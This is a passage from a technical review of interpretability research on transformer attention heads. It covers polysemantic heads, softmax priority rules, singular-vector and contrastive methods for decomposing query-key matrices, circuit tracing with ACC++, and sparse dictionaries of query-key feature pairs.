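Evidence from other models also suggests that the usual test for induction heads carries over to ordinary text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies induction heads on synthetic sequences and then disables them on web text. In OLMoE, at positions where induction would help, disabling four of these heads affected the model's top prediction 7.5 times as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. The heads do perform induction on real text, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they do other things too.

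### One head with three behaviours

The line-width head is in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, together with heads in the layer before, computes how many characters the line contains. Luger and colleagues noticed two more behaviours in its attention over the dataset. When the tokenizer has split a long word, the head often attends from the later part to the earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret". It also attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1, for example from "776" to "1".

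These three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers saw. The head's queries, keys and outputs each form distinct clusters for the three behaviours. The researchers labelled the points using simple rules about the tokens, independently of the projection, so the match between labels and clusters is reasonable evidence that the head itself treats the cases differently.

Even behaviours this easy to recognise can be hard to define exactly, as the cut-off at the year 1986 shows. The researchers have not yet run the most direct test of their account, which is to construct three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether together they reproduce the original.

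A head can be polysemantic without superposition because it can write in several directions. If it adds $(2, 0)$ to two residual stream coordinates for a year and $(0, 2)$ for a split word, a later unit that reads only the first coordinate will respond to years but not split words. If a single neuron had both meanings, distinguishing them would require other neurons, which is superposition by definition.

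A polysemantic head may also be involved in superposition if it shares its behaviours with other heads. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head shares its behaviours. If it does, a researcher would have to piece together each behaviour from several heads, whereas otherwise the head could be split into three using only its own weights.

### One behaviour without a clear description

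The answer-selection head is known from Anthropic's work on multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active contained one. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think the model is unlikely to use a whole head only for them. The head's attention patterns were hard to interpret, which they say is typical of middle layers, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

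Attributions on individual examples were more informative. The researchers already knew of a match between "correct answer" keys and queries from a model about to answer, and they found similar matches in a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key side had features for content the model had marked as relevant, and the query side had features for being about to produce that content. The OV circuit copied the content.

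However, the three examples used entirely different features, so the head might have one behaviour or many that follow the same template. The researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped to a similar direction. The closest features also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple choice. These features were almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix mapped them close together. The query side gave a similar result. When the researchers did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

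The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test. A description such as "attends to relevant content" could fit almost any head that copies something useful. A testable description would have to predict where the head attends in a new text, so that researchers could count its errors.

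### A head that picks the odd one out

The fourth head, also in a middle layer, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. Some examples contradicted the initial impression that it links things that belong together. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known as a Net. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

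Luger and colleagues therefore suspected that the head suppresses attention between members of the same set. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen about 20% of the time.

They also looked for the rule in the head's weights. They computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, using short sentences that named only that country or city. They then subtracted the average query and the average key, leaving only the differences between countries and between cities. The table gives the average cosine similarity between these query and key vectors, and between the residual stream vectors for countries and cities before the head's matrices act on them.

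| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of foreign cities | +0.01 |

Countries and their cities have slightly similar representations, but the query and key matrices make this similarity negative. Discordance heads, which attend when there is a mismatch, such as a banana being described as red, similarly tend to give matches low scores.

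The near-zero figure for foreign cities suggests that the foreign city receives most of the attention only because the country's own cities score lower. Suppose that the foreign city scores 0, that each of the country's four cities scores −3, and that the head ignores all other tokens. The foreign city then receives 0.83 of the attention and the others about 0.04 each. If all five cities belong to the country, each receives 0.20. The attention to each domestic city is then about five times as high, although its score is still −3.

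The rule was harder to confirm on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. The attributions traced this mainly to an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query paired with a "Zambian" feature in the key. The connection isn't visible from the tokens alone, because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a".

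Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, reduced it to 0.10. With the 51 other African countries as replacements, the median weight was 0.27. Both low weights fit same-set suppression. But Ivory Coast's weight is more than three times the median for the other foreign countries, so suppression alone does not explain why the head attended to it so strongly in the original passage.

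Many other passages did not clearly fit the rule, and some had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places. The 98% success rate comes from sentences written to test the rule, so we can infer little from it about how much of the head's ordinary activity the rule explains.

### Priority rules

The wins by default in the city sentences depend on competition in the softmax, which also makes the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" possible. An attention sink can add a third option. Suppose A scores 12, B scores 8 and the first token, which serves as the sink, scores 4. Ignoring other tokens, the weights are as follows.

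| Text contains | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Only B | – | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Neither | – | – | 1 |

The head attends to A if A is present, to B if A is absent, and does nothing if both are absent. QK attributions for one key at a time would miss this order of priority. Browsing a dataset could also mislead, because passages where the head attends to A and passages where it attends to B might look like two separate behaviours. This confusion is less likely with the line-width head, because its behaviours start from different kinds of query. To detect a priority rule, a researcher has to remove A from a text and check whether attention to B increases.

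A's priority over B also weakens as copies of B accumulate. The weight on A is $e^{4}$, or about 55, times the weight on one B, so about 55 copies of B together receive as much attention as A. In a long text, the head's behaviour can therefore depend on how many times each token appears, not just on which tokens are present.

Luger and colleagues leave open whether such rules are a fundamental part of attention. The simplest case, in which the fallback is an attention sink, occurs in real models. One example is the apostrophe head that Ran-Milo cites.

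*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* comes closest to testing competition between two meaningful tokens. It trains sparse autoencoders on the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small and looks for rules that predict when each feature is active. One feature marks the end of a web address and is active when the head attends from "com" back to "://". If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://", which weakens the feature. In effect, the head attends to "twitter" if it is present and otherwise to "://".

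The researchers looked for similar distractors by comparing coefficients. A distractor had to have a higher coefficient with the query feature than the usual key feature did, and attending to it had to lower the output feature's activation. Most of the features they examined had at least one distractor. Between 5 and 25% of the examples that matched a feature's usual pattern also contained its distractor, and the feature tended to be less active in those examples.

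In a further test in the first layer, adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text weakened the output feature more with each copy. Any added word takes some attention, so part of the decline may not be specific to distractors. The results still make it likely that competition affects many heads in GPT-2 small, but they don't establish how often a head in a larger model relies on competition to carry out a rule.

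### Other heads and other models

Luger and colleagues chose their four heads partly because they looked promising to study. The line-width head, for example, stood out because its behaviours separated cleanly. The case studies show what can occur in a head, but not how many heads have one behaviour, several, or none that a person could describe. All four heads come from one model, and heads that attend over long distances have received little study. Other researchers can now look more widely using HeadVis, which Neuronpedia offers for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

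A different approach gives the precise descriptions that the answer-selection head lacks. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern, calculated as the sum of the smaller of the two weights at each position divided by the sum of the larger. They then picked the best program for each head from the whole collection. The average overlap is 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama in the main text, but 61% and 67% in an appendix. All these figures are for TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories much narrower than ordinary text.

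A program can also have a high overlap with a head and still miss most of what is interesting about it. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token and uses the rest for something more complicated. A program that always attends to the first token has an overlap of $0.9 / 1.1$, or 82%, without describing the rest. First-token programs were the best match for a substantial fraction of heads in GPT-2.

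Hayes and colleagues therefore also replaced heads with their programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. But in TinyLlama, until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, the programs did no better than removing the heads. They take this to mean that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks. The programs did better than removal once the replaced heads included ones that contribute more.

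Here, as in HeadVis, some heads follow rules simple enough to write down, but the two studies differ on which heads are easiest to explain. In GPT-2, programs fitted later layers better than earlier ones, whereas Luger and colleagues found early heads easier to read from tokens. The studies used different models, texts and standards for a good explanation, so it is hard to say why their findings differ. Hayes and colleagues also found higher overlaps in larger models and suggest that heads in those models have narrower roles, but more attention to the first token could produce the same trend.

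Studies of real code and of reasoning also find patterns that recur across inputs, but neither establishes whether a head has one behaviour or several. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) collected attention patterns from StarCoder2 models completing real Java code, because they doubted that findings from handcrafted prompts generalise. Patterns recurred across many inputs, and the researchers could use them to predict, with 55 to 70% accuracy depending on the task, whether a completion would be correct. The patterns help locate heads worth studying, but they don't identify the features that direct those heads' attention.

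*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many heads in Llama and Qwen models contribute to several steps of a deductive argument, such as reading facts and rules, and calls these heads polysemantic. But the steps belong to one task, so some of these heads may have a single broad behaviour, as the answer-selection head seems to.

The best evidence that one behaviour can extend over several heads comes from a 67-million-parameter model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's weight matrices into rank-1 pieces that can span all the heads in a layer. One head in the second layer would usually count as a previous-token head, but it gives the previous token only about 60% of its attention on average. Removing a single query-side piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in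 every head in that layer that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query-side piece had no distinguishable effect.

The same query-side piece also interacts with a key-side piece for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This interaction contributes to attention in most of the layer's heads, at distances that vary from head to head. Both behaviours are spread over several heads, including the previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid calling this superposition because they reserve the term for layers that perform more computations than there are heads sharing them. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is difficult to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. They know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. The previous-token behaviour would not qualify, because it is already visible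 in single heads.

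## Splitting the query-key matrix into a few directions

Explaining an attention score by pairs of features requires a sparse autoencoder, and the explanation can only be as good as the features the autoencoder finds. But a head's QK matrix has low rank, so the head reads only a small part of the residual stream. Several groups have therefore searched for the directions that matter in the matrix, or in the queries and keys it produces, without first training an autoencoder.

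### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices. For a head's QK matrix, it gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_n \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^{T}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_n \sigma_n\,(u_n \cdot x_i)(v_n \cdot x_j)$$

Each $u_n$ is a direction that the head reads at the query position, and $v_n$ is the matching direction at the key position. The singular value $\sigma_n$ is never negative and scales the pair's contribution to the attention score. The query directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the key directions.

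Each query direction is paired with exactly one key direction, so a head of rank 64 has only 64 terms, compared with about 10,000 in a QK attribution. The sum also has no error term.

But a matrix can be a sum of rank-1 matrices in many ways, and the model need not use the one that this decomposition picks. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score when query and key agree in colour and 3 points when they agree in shape. With $c$ and $s$ for colour and shape, the score is

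$$3\,(c_q c_k + s_q s_k) = \tfrac{3}{2}(c_q + s_q)(c_k + s_k) + \tfrac{3}{2}(c_q - s_q)(c_k - s_k)$$

The decomposition may return either colour and shape or the two mixtures on the right, because both pairs satisfy its definition. If colour counted for 4 points and shape for 2, the decomposition would have to return colour and shape.

*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan et al., 2024) applied the decomposition to models that process an image as a sequence of patches. It found that early layers attend more to similar patches and that late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones. Many pairs of singular vectors had a recognisable meaning, such as attention between parts of one object or between foreground and background. A recognisable pair may still contribute little to the attention on a particular input, so a further step is needed to identify which pairs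 matter for that input.

### Attention-causal communication

Franco and Crovella (2025) formalise this in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components (token embeddings, attention heads or MLP layers) such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

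The softmax weight is not a sum of contributions, so Franco and Crovella replace it with a linear quantity that they call relative attention. For a query at position $i$ that can attend to $m$ tokens, the relative attention of token $j$ is its score minus the mean of the other scores:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \neq j} s_{il}$$

Like the softmax, this doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores. Because it is linear, it splits into one term for each pair of singular vectors. Franco and Crovella take the smallest set of terms that adds up to the total, and the directions in those terms form the subspace. They then split the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and keep the smallest set whose contributions within the subspace reach the total. Repeating this for the heads in that set traces a circuit for a single prompt, using one forward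 pass.

If a token's softmax weight is above $1/m$, its relative attention is positive. Such a token has an above-average exponential $e^{s_{ij}}$, and the average exponential is at least as large as the exponential of the average score, so the token's score must also be above average. But positive relative attention does not guarantee a weight above $1/m$, as the first row below shows for the first of three tokens.

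| Scores of the three tokens | Relative attention of the first | Softmax weight of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, −10 | 4.5 | 0.12 |
| 1, 3, −20 | 9.5 | 0.12 |
| 1, 5, −10 | 3.5 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the token has positive relative attention although its weight is well below one third. Lowering the score of a token that already receives no attention more than doubles the relative attention and leaves the weight unchanged. Raising the main rival's score cuts the weight to less than a sixth, but relative attention falls only from 4.5 to 3.5. All other tokens contribute equally to the mean, whereas those with the highest scores dominate the softmax. In a text of 1,001 tokens, raising one rival's score by 5 points would lower relative attention by 0.005.

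Even with this approximation, Franco and Crovella consistently found small subspaces, and changing the activations within them affected the model's task performance. These interventions barely changed the direction of the residual stream, so the effects did not come from large disturbances. They also found signals responsible for attention sinks, which they call control signals. When the models completed sentences like the John and Mary example, these signals acted on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B.

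### Measuring contributions through the softmax

A later version of the method, ACC++, drops relative attention. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, report that the linear substitute had added spurious components to the circuits. Their method traces the query side of an attention weight in four steps:

1. Choose a head and two tokens between which it attends.
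2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's query-side singular vectors. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the softmax weight, using integrated gradients. Remove them in that order, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

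The key side works the same way, using the key-side singular vectors, but the calculation also covers the competing keys. With 144 earlier components and 64 directions, a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 9,200 candidates on each side. That is nearly as many terms as in a QK attribution, but the method selects among them automatically.

When a head is saturated, removing each signal on its own can make them all look unimportant. Removing signals cumulatively avoids this error. In the earlier example of two features that each add 5 to a token's score, ACC++ with a threshold of 0.6 would remove the first feature, leaving the weight at 0.99, and then remove the second. It stops as soon as the weight is below the threshold, so a trace can omit signals that also supported the attention. Signals that lowered the weight rank last and will usually be missing too.

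The new method's circuits are much smaller than the older method's. The table gives average sizes on the John and Mary task. Nodes are components, and edges are the signals between them.

| Model | Nodes, old method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, old method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

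Most edges use a single singular direction. This suggests that a few directions may be enough to explain a head's attention between two particular tokens, even if the head has rank 64 or more, although other pairs may involve other directions.

The smaller circuits pass the attention test because the method keeps removing signals until they do. The effect of interventions on the model's answers is more independent evidence. Franco, Rohr and colleagues removed subsets of the signals, and this often measurably changed task performance, while the residual stream kept nearly the same length and a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original.

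They also had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. In a second prompt, they asked a model to judge which texts fitted the description, from a mix of the signal's top texts and random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its top texts significantly more often than the random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a low bar, since for a typical Gemma signal about four in ten of the texts the judge accepted were random.

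The descriptions helped explain why circuits for the same task differ. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second of the two names. Four heads in GPT-2 small mark "Kelly" with a signal that the automatic description calls "second item in a parallel pair". A later head attends to "Kelly" because of this signal and copies the name to the output. When the answer is the first name, the same later head copies it but relies on more general signals about parallel and repeated structure. A circuit diagram that lists only heads would not show this difference.

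In GPT-2 small, the circuits varied mostly with the order of the names, whereas in Pythia-160M the exact wording mattered more. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some signals between them were specific to one language.

ACC++ is limited in practice because its threshold is set by a rule of thumb and it cannot trace through an MLP layer. If an MLP wrote a signal, the trace identifies the layer but not what caused the MLP to write it. In models with rotary position embeddings, ACC++ applies the rotation to the residual stream vectors. This lets each head keep one matrix, but a singular vector then corresponds to a different direction in the original stream at each position.

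### When singular vectors match features

Both tracing methods work best if singular vectors correspond to features that the model uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses a toy model with known features to study when this should happen.

The toy model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and learned to reconstruct which ones were present. Its attention head learned to attend when one particular feature appeared in the query and another in the key. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along those features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognise 20 pairs of different importance, and all 20 aligned with singular vectors.

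Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so several of them can align with features only if those features are nearly at right angles too. Training produced this arrangement in the toy model. The features the head used moved away from the others, which reduced interference when the model reconstructed its input. A theorem in the paper shows that such a model favours this arrangement when the head's weights are fixed.

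Another theorem covers a head that looks for a single pair of features, $x_1$ in the query and $y_1$ in the key. After training, its QK matrix has rank 1, with singular vectors

$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

where $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x x^T$ over all query-side features and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same for the key side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, these matrices are multiples of the identity and the alignment is exact.

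Otherwise, a singular vector points in the direction that distinguishes its feature from the others. Suppose the only two query features are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives $u = (0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $x_2$ and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $x_1$. The head can therefore respond to $x_1$ and not to $x_2$, but a researcher who took $u$ for $x_1$ itself would be somewhat wrong.

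Features in real models are unevenly spread. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella estimated this unevenness in GPT-2 from its sparse autoencoder features and reproduced it in the toy model. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, even near the highest unevenness they had measured. Alignment also became less complete when the head had to recognise more features than it had dimensions. Some features then shared directions, though most singular vectors still aligned.

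Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers tested a prediction. If singular vectors match features and only a few features drive a head's attention, then relative attention should split into a few large terms and many small ones. In Pythia-160M heads that help solve the John and Mary task, relative attention became concentrated in fewer terms as training progressed, until one to four terms were typically enough to reach the total. Most of the GPT-2 heads tested gave similar results.

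The concentration disappeared when the singular vectors were rotated at random and the singular values were left unchanged, so it did not merely come from a few large singular values. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. Simplifying a head by keeping only its largest singular values could therefore discard the directions that matter most.

Counting the terms needed to reach the total can overstate how simple a head is when positive and negative terms cancel. If four terms contribute 6, 5, −4 and −3, their total is 4. The first term alone exceeds that, so the count is one, although all four terms are large. A measure based on the absolute size of every term avoids this problem, and it showed the same trend in Pythia.

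The rotation test is good evidence that singular vectors are special directions for these heads, but the heads all come from one task. The test also does not show that each vector represents one feature. The low share of interpretable signals in Gemma-2 2B is a reason for caution, though it could also be due to poor automatic descriptions.

### Contrasting matches with mismatches

Instead of taking directions from the weights and then asking what they mean, a researcher can start with a property and ask where a head represents it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this by comparing keys that match the query in that property with keys that do not. They work with the head's query vectors $q$ and key vectors $k$ and compute

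$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{T} \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{T} \mid \text{mismatch}\big]$$

Anything that is equally common in both conditions cancels. For example, suppose that the first coordinate of each query and key is +1 or −1 for its colour, the second is +1 or −1 for its shape, and the two properties are independent. The contrast is between keys with the same colour as the query and keys with a different colour. In both conditions, 70% of the keys happen to have the query's shape. Then

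$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$\Delta C$ no longer depends on shape, and one direction remains on each side. In general, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the query-side and key-side directions for the property. Lee and colleagues estimate its rank as the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of their squares.

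The researchers first tested the method on small attention heads. Each head saw 16 vectors, each with a label and two hidden codes. Another vector contained the codes of one of the 16, and the head had to retrieve the matching vector's label. The researchers chose how many dimensions each code had, so they knew which ranks the method should find. It recovered these ranks as long as both codes fitted into the head's dimensions. When they did not fit, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the method gave wrong ranks.

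Lee and colleagues tested the recovered subspaces by swapping the coordinates in those subspaces between the key that the head attended to and another key. Swapping both codes moved all the attention to the other position. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct on two kinds of prompt. One lists items and asks for those in a certain category, such as fruits. The other describes items in boxes and asks which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A model can answer the second kind by tracking that the jam came second and picking the second box, or by finding the box associated with jam. The table summarises the results for Llama.

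| Property that query and key share | Rank of its subspace | Effect of exchanging it between keys |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 for each of five categories | With all five directions, moves some of the attention |
| Order in the list | Usually 2 or 3 | Moves some of the attention |
| Identity of the item | Usually 9 or 10 | Moves some of the attention |
| Order and identity together | – | Moves most of the attention |

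Random subspaces had far weaker effects, so the method found directions that these heads use. The prompts used to test the order subspace asked about different items than the prompts used to compute it, so the result is less likely to depend on particular words. Luger and colleagues guessed that most attention behaviours may fit in rank 2 to 6. Order fits that range, but matching an item's identity needs a higher rank.

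The interventions are needed because $\Delta C$ alone doesn't show that a property affects attention. The average difference in score between matching and mismatching keys is the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$, divided by $\sqrt d$. If a head represented colour in the first coordinate of the query and the second coordinate of the key, $\Delta C$ would have a large off-diagonal entry, but matching colours would not change the score.

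Once the subspaces are known, the attention score splits exactly into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. Lee and colleagues show this for an example prompt, where some of the score remains unexplained, but they don't report how large that share is across a dataset. Identity contributed more than order in the example, perhaps only because its subspace has more dimensions. If the two subspaces overlap, the result also depends on which one the researcher removes first. The category experiment also suggests that the account is incomplete, since exchanging the category directions moved only part of the attention.

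The researcher must name the property beforehand and write prompts that vary it while holding everything else constant. The method can therefore confirm and locate a suspected behaviour but would not reveal an unexpected one, such as the line-width head's attention within years. The property the researcher names may also differ from the unit the model uses. In the toy experiments, heads often split one code further into independent parts.

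### Learning the pieces from the whole model

Bushnaq and colleagues found previous-token behaviour spread over several heads using their parameter decomposition, which does not require them to name a property in advance. They compare it to a singular value decomposition that allows more pieces than the matrix has dimensions and chooses them by their effects on the rest of the network. The pieces need not be at right angles, so they could in principle match features that overlap.

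The method trains the rank-1 pieces together with a small network that predicts which of them the model needs at each token. Training keeps the number of needed pieces low and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the rest are partly or wholly removed. The method picks some removals at random and others to change the output as much as possible. Because training compares outputs of the whole model, it includes the effect of the softmax.

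In the QK circuit, each query-side piece $c$ reads a direction $a_c$ and writes a vector $p^h_c$ into the queries of head $h$. Each key-side piece $c'$ reads $b_{c'}$ and writes $r^h_{c'}$ into the keys. Leaving aside rotary position embeddings, the matrix for head $h$ is approximately

$$W^h_{QK} \approx \sum_{c,\,c'} a_c\,\big(p^h_c \cdot r^h_{c'}\big)\, b_{c'}^{T}$$

All heads in a layer share the directions $a_c$ and $b_{c'}$, and only the number in brackets differs from head to head. This lets us describe a behaviour once, even if several heads perform it.

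In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found only 15 query-side and 48 key-side pieces in use, which make 720 pairs for all six heads. Separate singular value decompositions would give 768 pairs, because each head has 128 dimensions. The difference is larger on the query side, where the heads together seem to rely on at most 15 directions. If the decomposition is accurate, these heads are much simpler than their size suggests.

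One query-side piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with a key-side piece for "it" and another for words such as "there", mainly in one head. The query-side piece is strongly active on most such verbs, but the method usually marks it as needed only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there". This is expected, because the score is a product of the two sides. The match is imprecise because the head sometimes attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

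With every piece of the decomposition in place, the model's prediction loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the pieces marked as needed raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off the researchers chose. The original model reached that level after about 8 to 12% of its training. The decomposition covers the attention and MLP layers together, so these figures don't show how much of the loss comes from attention.

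A harder test is to remove the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces. When an optimiser had 20 steps to search for that combination, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. With 320 steps it was 40.2, which means the predictions had broken down completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every possible combination, but they acknowledge that theirs is not at all robust when the optimiser has 160 steps or more. They still consider the approach more or less ready for larger models.

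## Learning a dictionary of query-key features

QK attributions explain one attention score at a time, with about 10,000 pairs of features for each. Several groups have looked for a fixed dictionary of feature pairs that accounts for a head's attention on any text. Only a few pairs would be active for any two tokens, and their contributions would add up to scores that give the right attention pattern.

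### Feature tables from a head's weights

The approach that takes the least compute uses an existing sparse autoencoder. Each pair of features has a fixed coefficient in a head, so a researcher can compute all the coefficients without running the model. An autoencoder with 16,384 features gives about 268 million coefficients per head, and the largest ones should show what the head compares.

One researcher built such tables for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using Google DeepMind's open autoencoders and automatically written feature labels. The OV tables were generally easier to read than the QK tables. In one head's OV table, for example, a feature for scientific studies promotes a feature for completed actions, which fits the way scientists report their work. In the same head's QK table, one query feature for numerical patterns in lists appears in 14 of the 31 largest entries. The key features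 paired with it include those for the Hall of Fame, surfaces and full stops.

In another head, many of the largest QK entries pair a feature with itself, and they often come in groups of four:

| | Key: conditional phrases | Key: performance metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Query: conditional phrases | 0.328 | −0.327 |
| Query: performance metrics | −0.324 | 0.322 |

A single rank-1 comparison would produce this arrangement if the two features lay at opposite ends of the direction it compares, so the four entries may reflect one interaction that neither label describes.

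Poor labels and a small dictionary explain some of the difficulty, and the tables also leave out rotary position embeddings. But even with perfect labels, a large coefficient can be unimportant, because it affects attention only if both features are active in the same text, with the key feature at the query's position or earlier. A model may even give two features similar directions in a head because the interference does no harm if they never occur together.

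### Which feature would win

A pair with a large coefficient may also lose to pairs with larger ones. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore apply a softmax to each row of the table:

$$\alpha_{ac} = \frac{e^{s_{ac}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{ac'}}}$$

The coefficient of query feature $a$ with key feature $c$ is $s_{ac}$. Before computing it, the method normalises each decoder vector separately, as the next attention layer would. The resulting $\alpha_{ac}$ is the share of attention that feature $a$ would give to feature $c$ if every feature in the dictionary were a separate token with nothing else in its residual stream.

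Liu and Deng call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten key features. They call a feature a key hub if, in at least one head, it receives on average more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest query features. The table gives the average share of features that qualify in each layer.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
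| Gemma-2 2B | 39.54% | 2.90% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 53.82% | 6.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.75% | 0.85% |

In the Gemma models, the number of such features rises and falls every two layers, matching the models' alternation between layers that attend to a local window and layers that attend to the whole text. This match suggests that the tables reflect something real about the heads. Llama has no such alternation, and its numbers don't oscillate.

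To test whether the features affect attention in practice, Liu and Deng removed each one from the residual stream on a text where it was strongly active. For comparison, they removed a non-specialist feature of similar size that was active at the same token. Removing the query specialist changed the head's attention more in 93 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, and removing the key hub did so in 88 to 98%. The changes for key hubs were small in absolute terms, typically about 0.001 in the average attention from later tokens. The experiment shows that features identified by the tables influence a head, but it doesn't test whether a query feature attends to the particular key features that the table predicts, because the measure covers any change in attention.

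Competition among features also differs from competition among the tokens of a real prompt. Liu and Deng point out that only a few hundred features might be active in a prompt, while their softmax normalises each feature's score over the whole dictionary. They suggest that this partly explains the low figures for Llama, whose autoencoder has twice as many features as Gemma's. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several, each with a lower score.

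In a real prompt, the scores of features on the same token add up instead of competing. Suppose a query feature scores 3 with key feature A, 3 with B and 4 with C. A softmax over the features gives C a weight of 0.58 and A and B 0.21 each. But if one token has both A and B and another has only C, the first token scores 6 and receives 0.88 of the attention.

Normalising each feature alone also exaggerates its strength, because on a real token it shares the residual stream with many others. If two features each make up a fifth of the normalised vector at their positions, their contribution to the score is 1/25 of the value in the table. Scores of 10 and 5 in the table would shrink to 0.4 and 0.2, and the stronger pair's share of attention would fall from 0.99 to 0.55. Liu and Deng found that skipping the normalisation hardly changes the ranking of features by total score, but the softmax also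 depends on the size of the scores. The shares in the table are therefore better for comparing layers than for estimating how concentrated attention is in real text.

### Training a dictionary to reproduce the pattern

An alternative is to train the dictionary on attention itself. Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on a head's queries and keys would find query features and key features without showing which pairs matter. They would also use capacity on differences that the softmax removes. If one token scores 4, another token's weight is close to zero whether it scores −5 or −8, but the autoencoders would still be trained to reproduce that difference.

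In 2024, researchers tried to avoid both problems with a method called bilinear sparse dictionary learning, which they applied to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. It seems to be the first attempt to learn a dictionary of feature pairs from attention patterns. Training had two stages:

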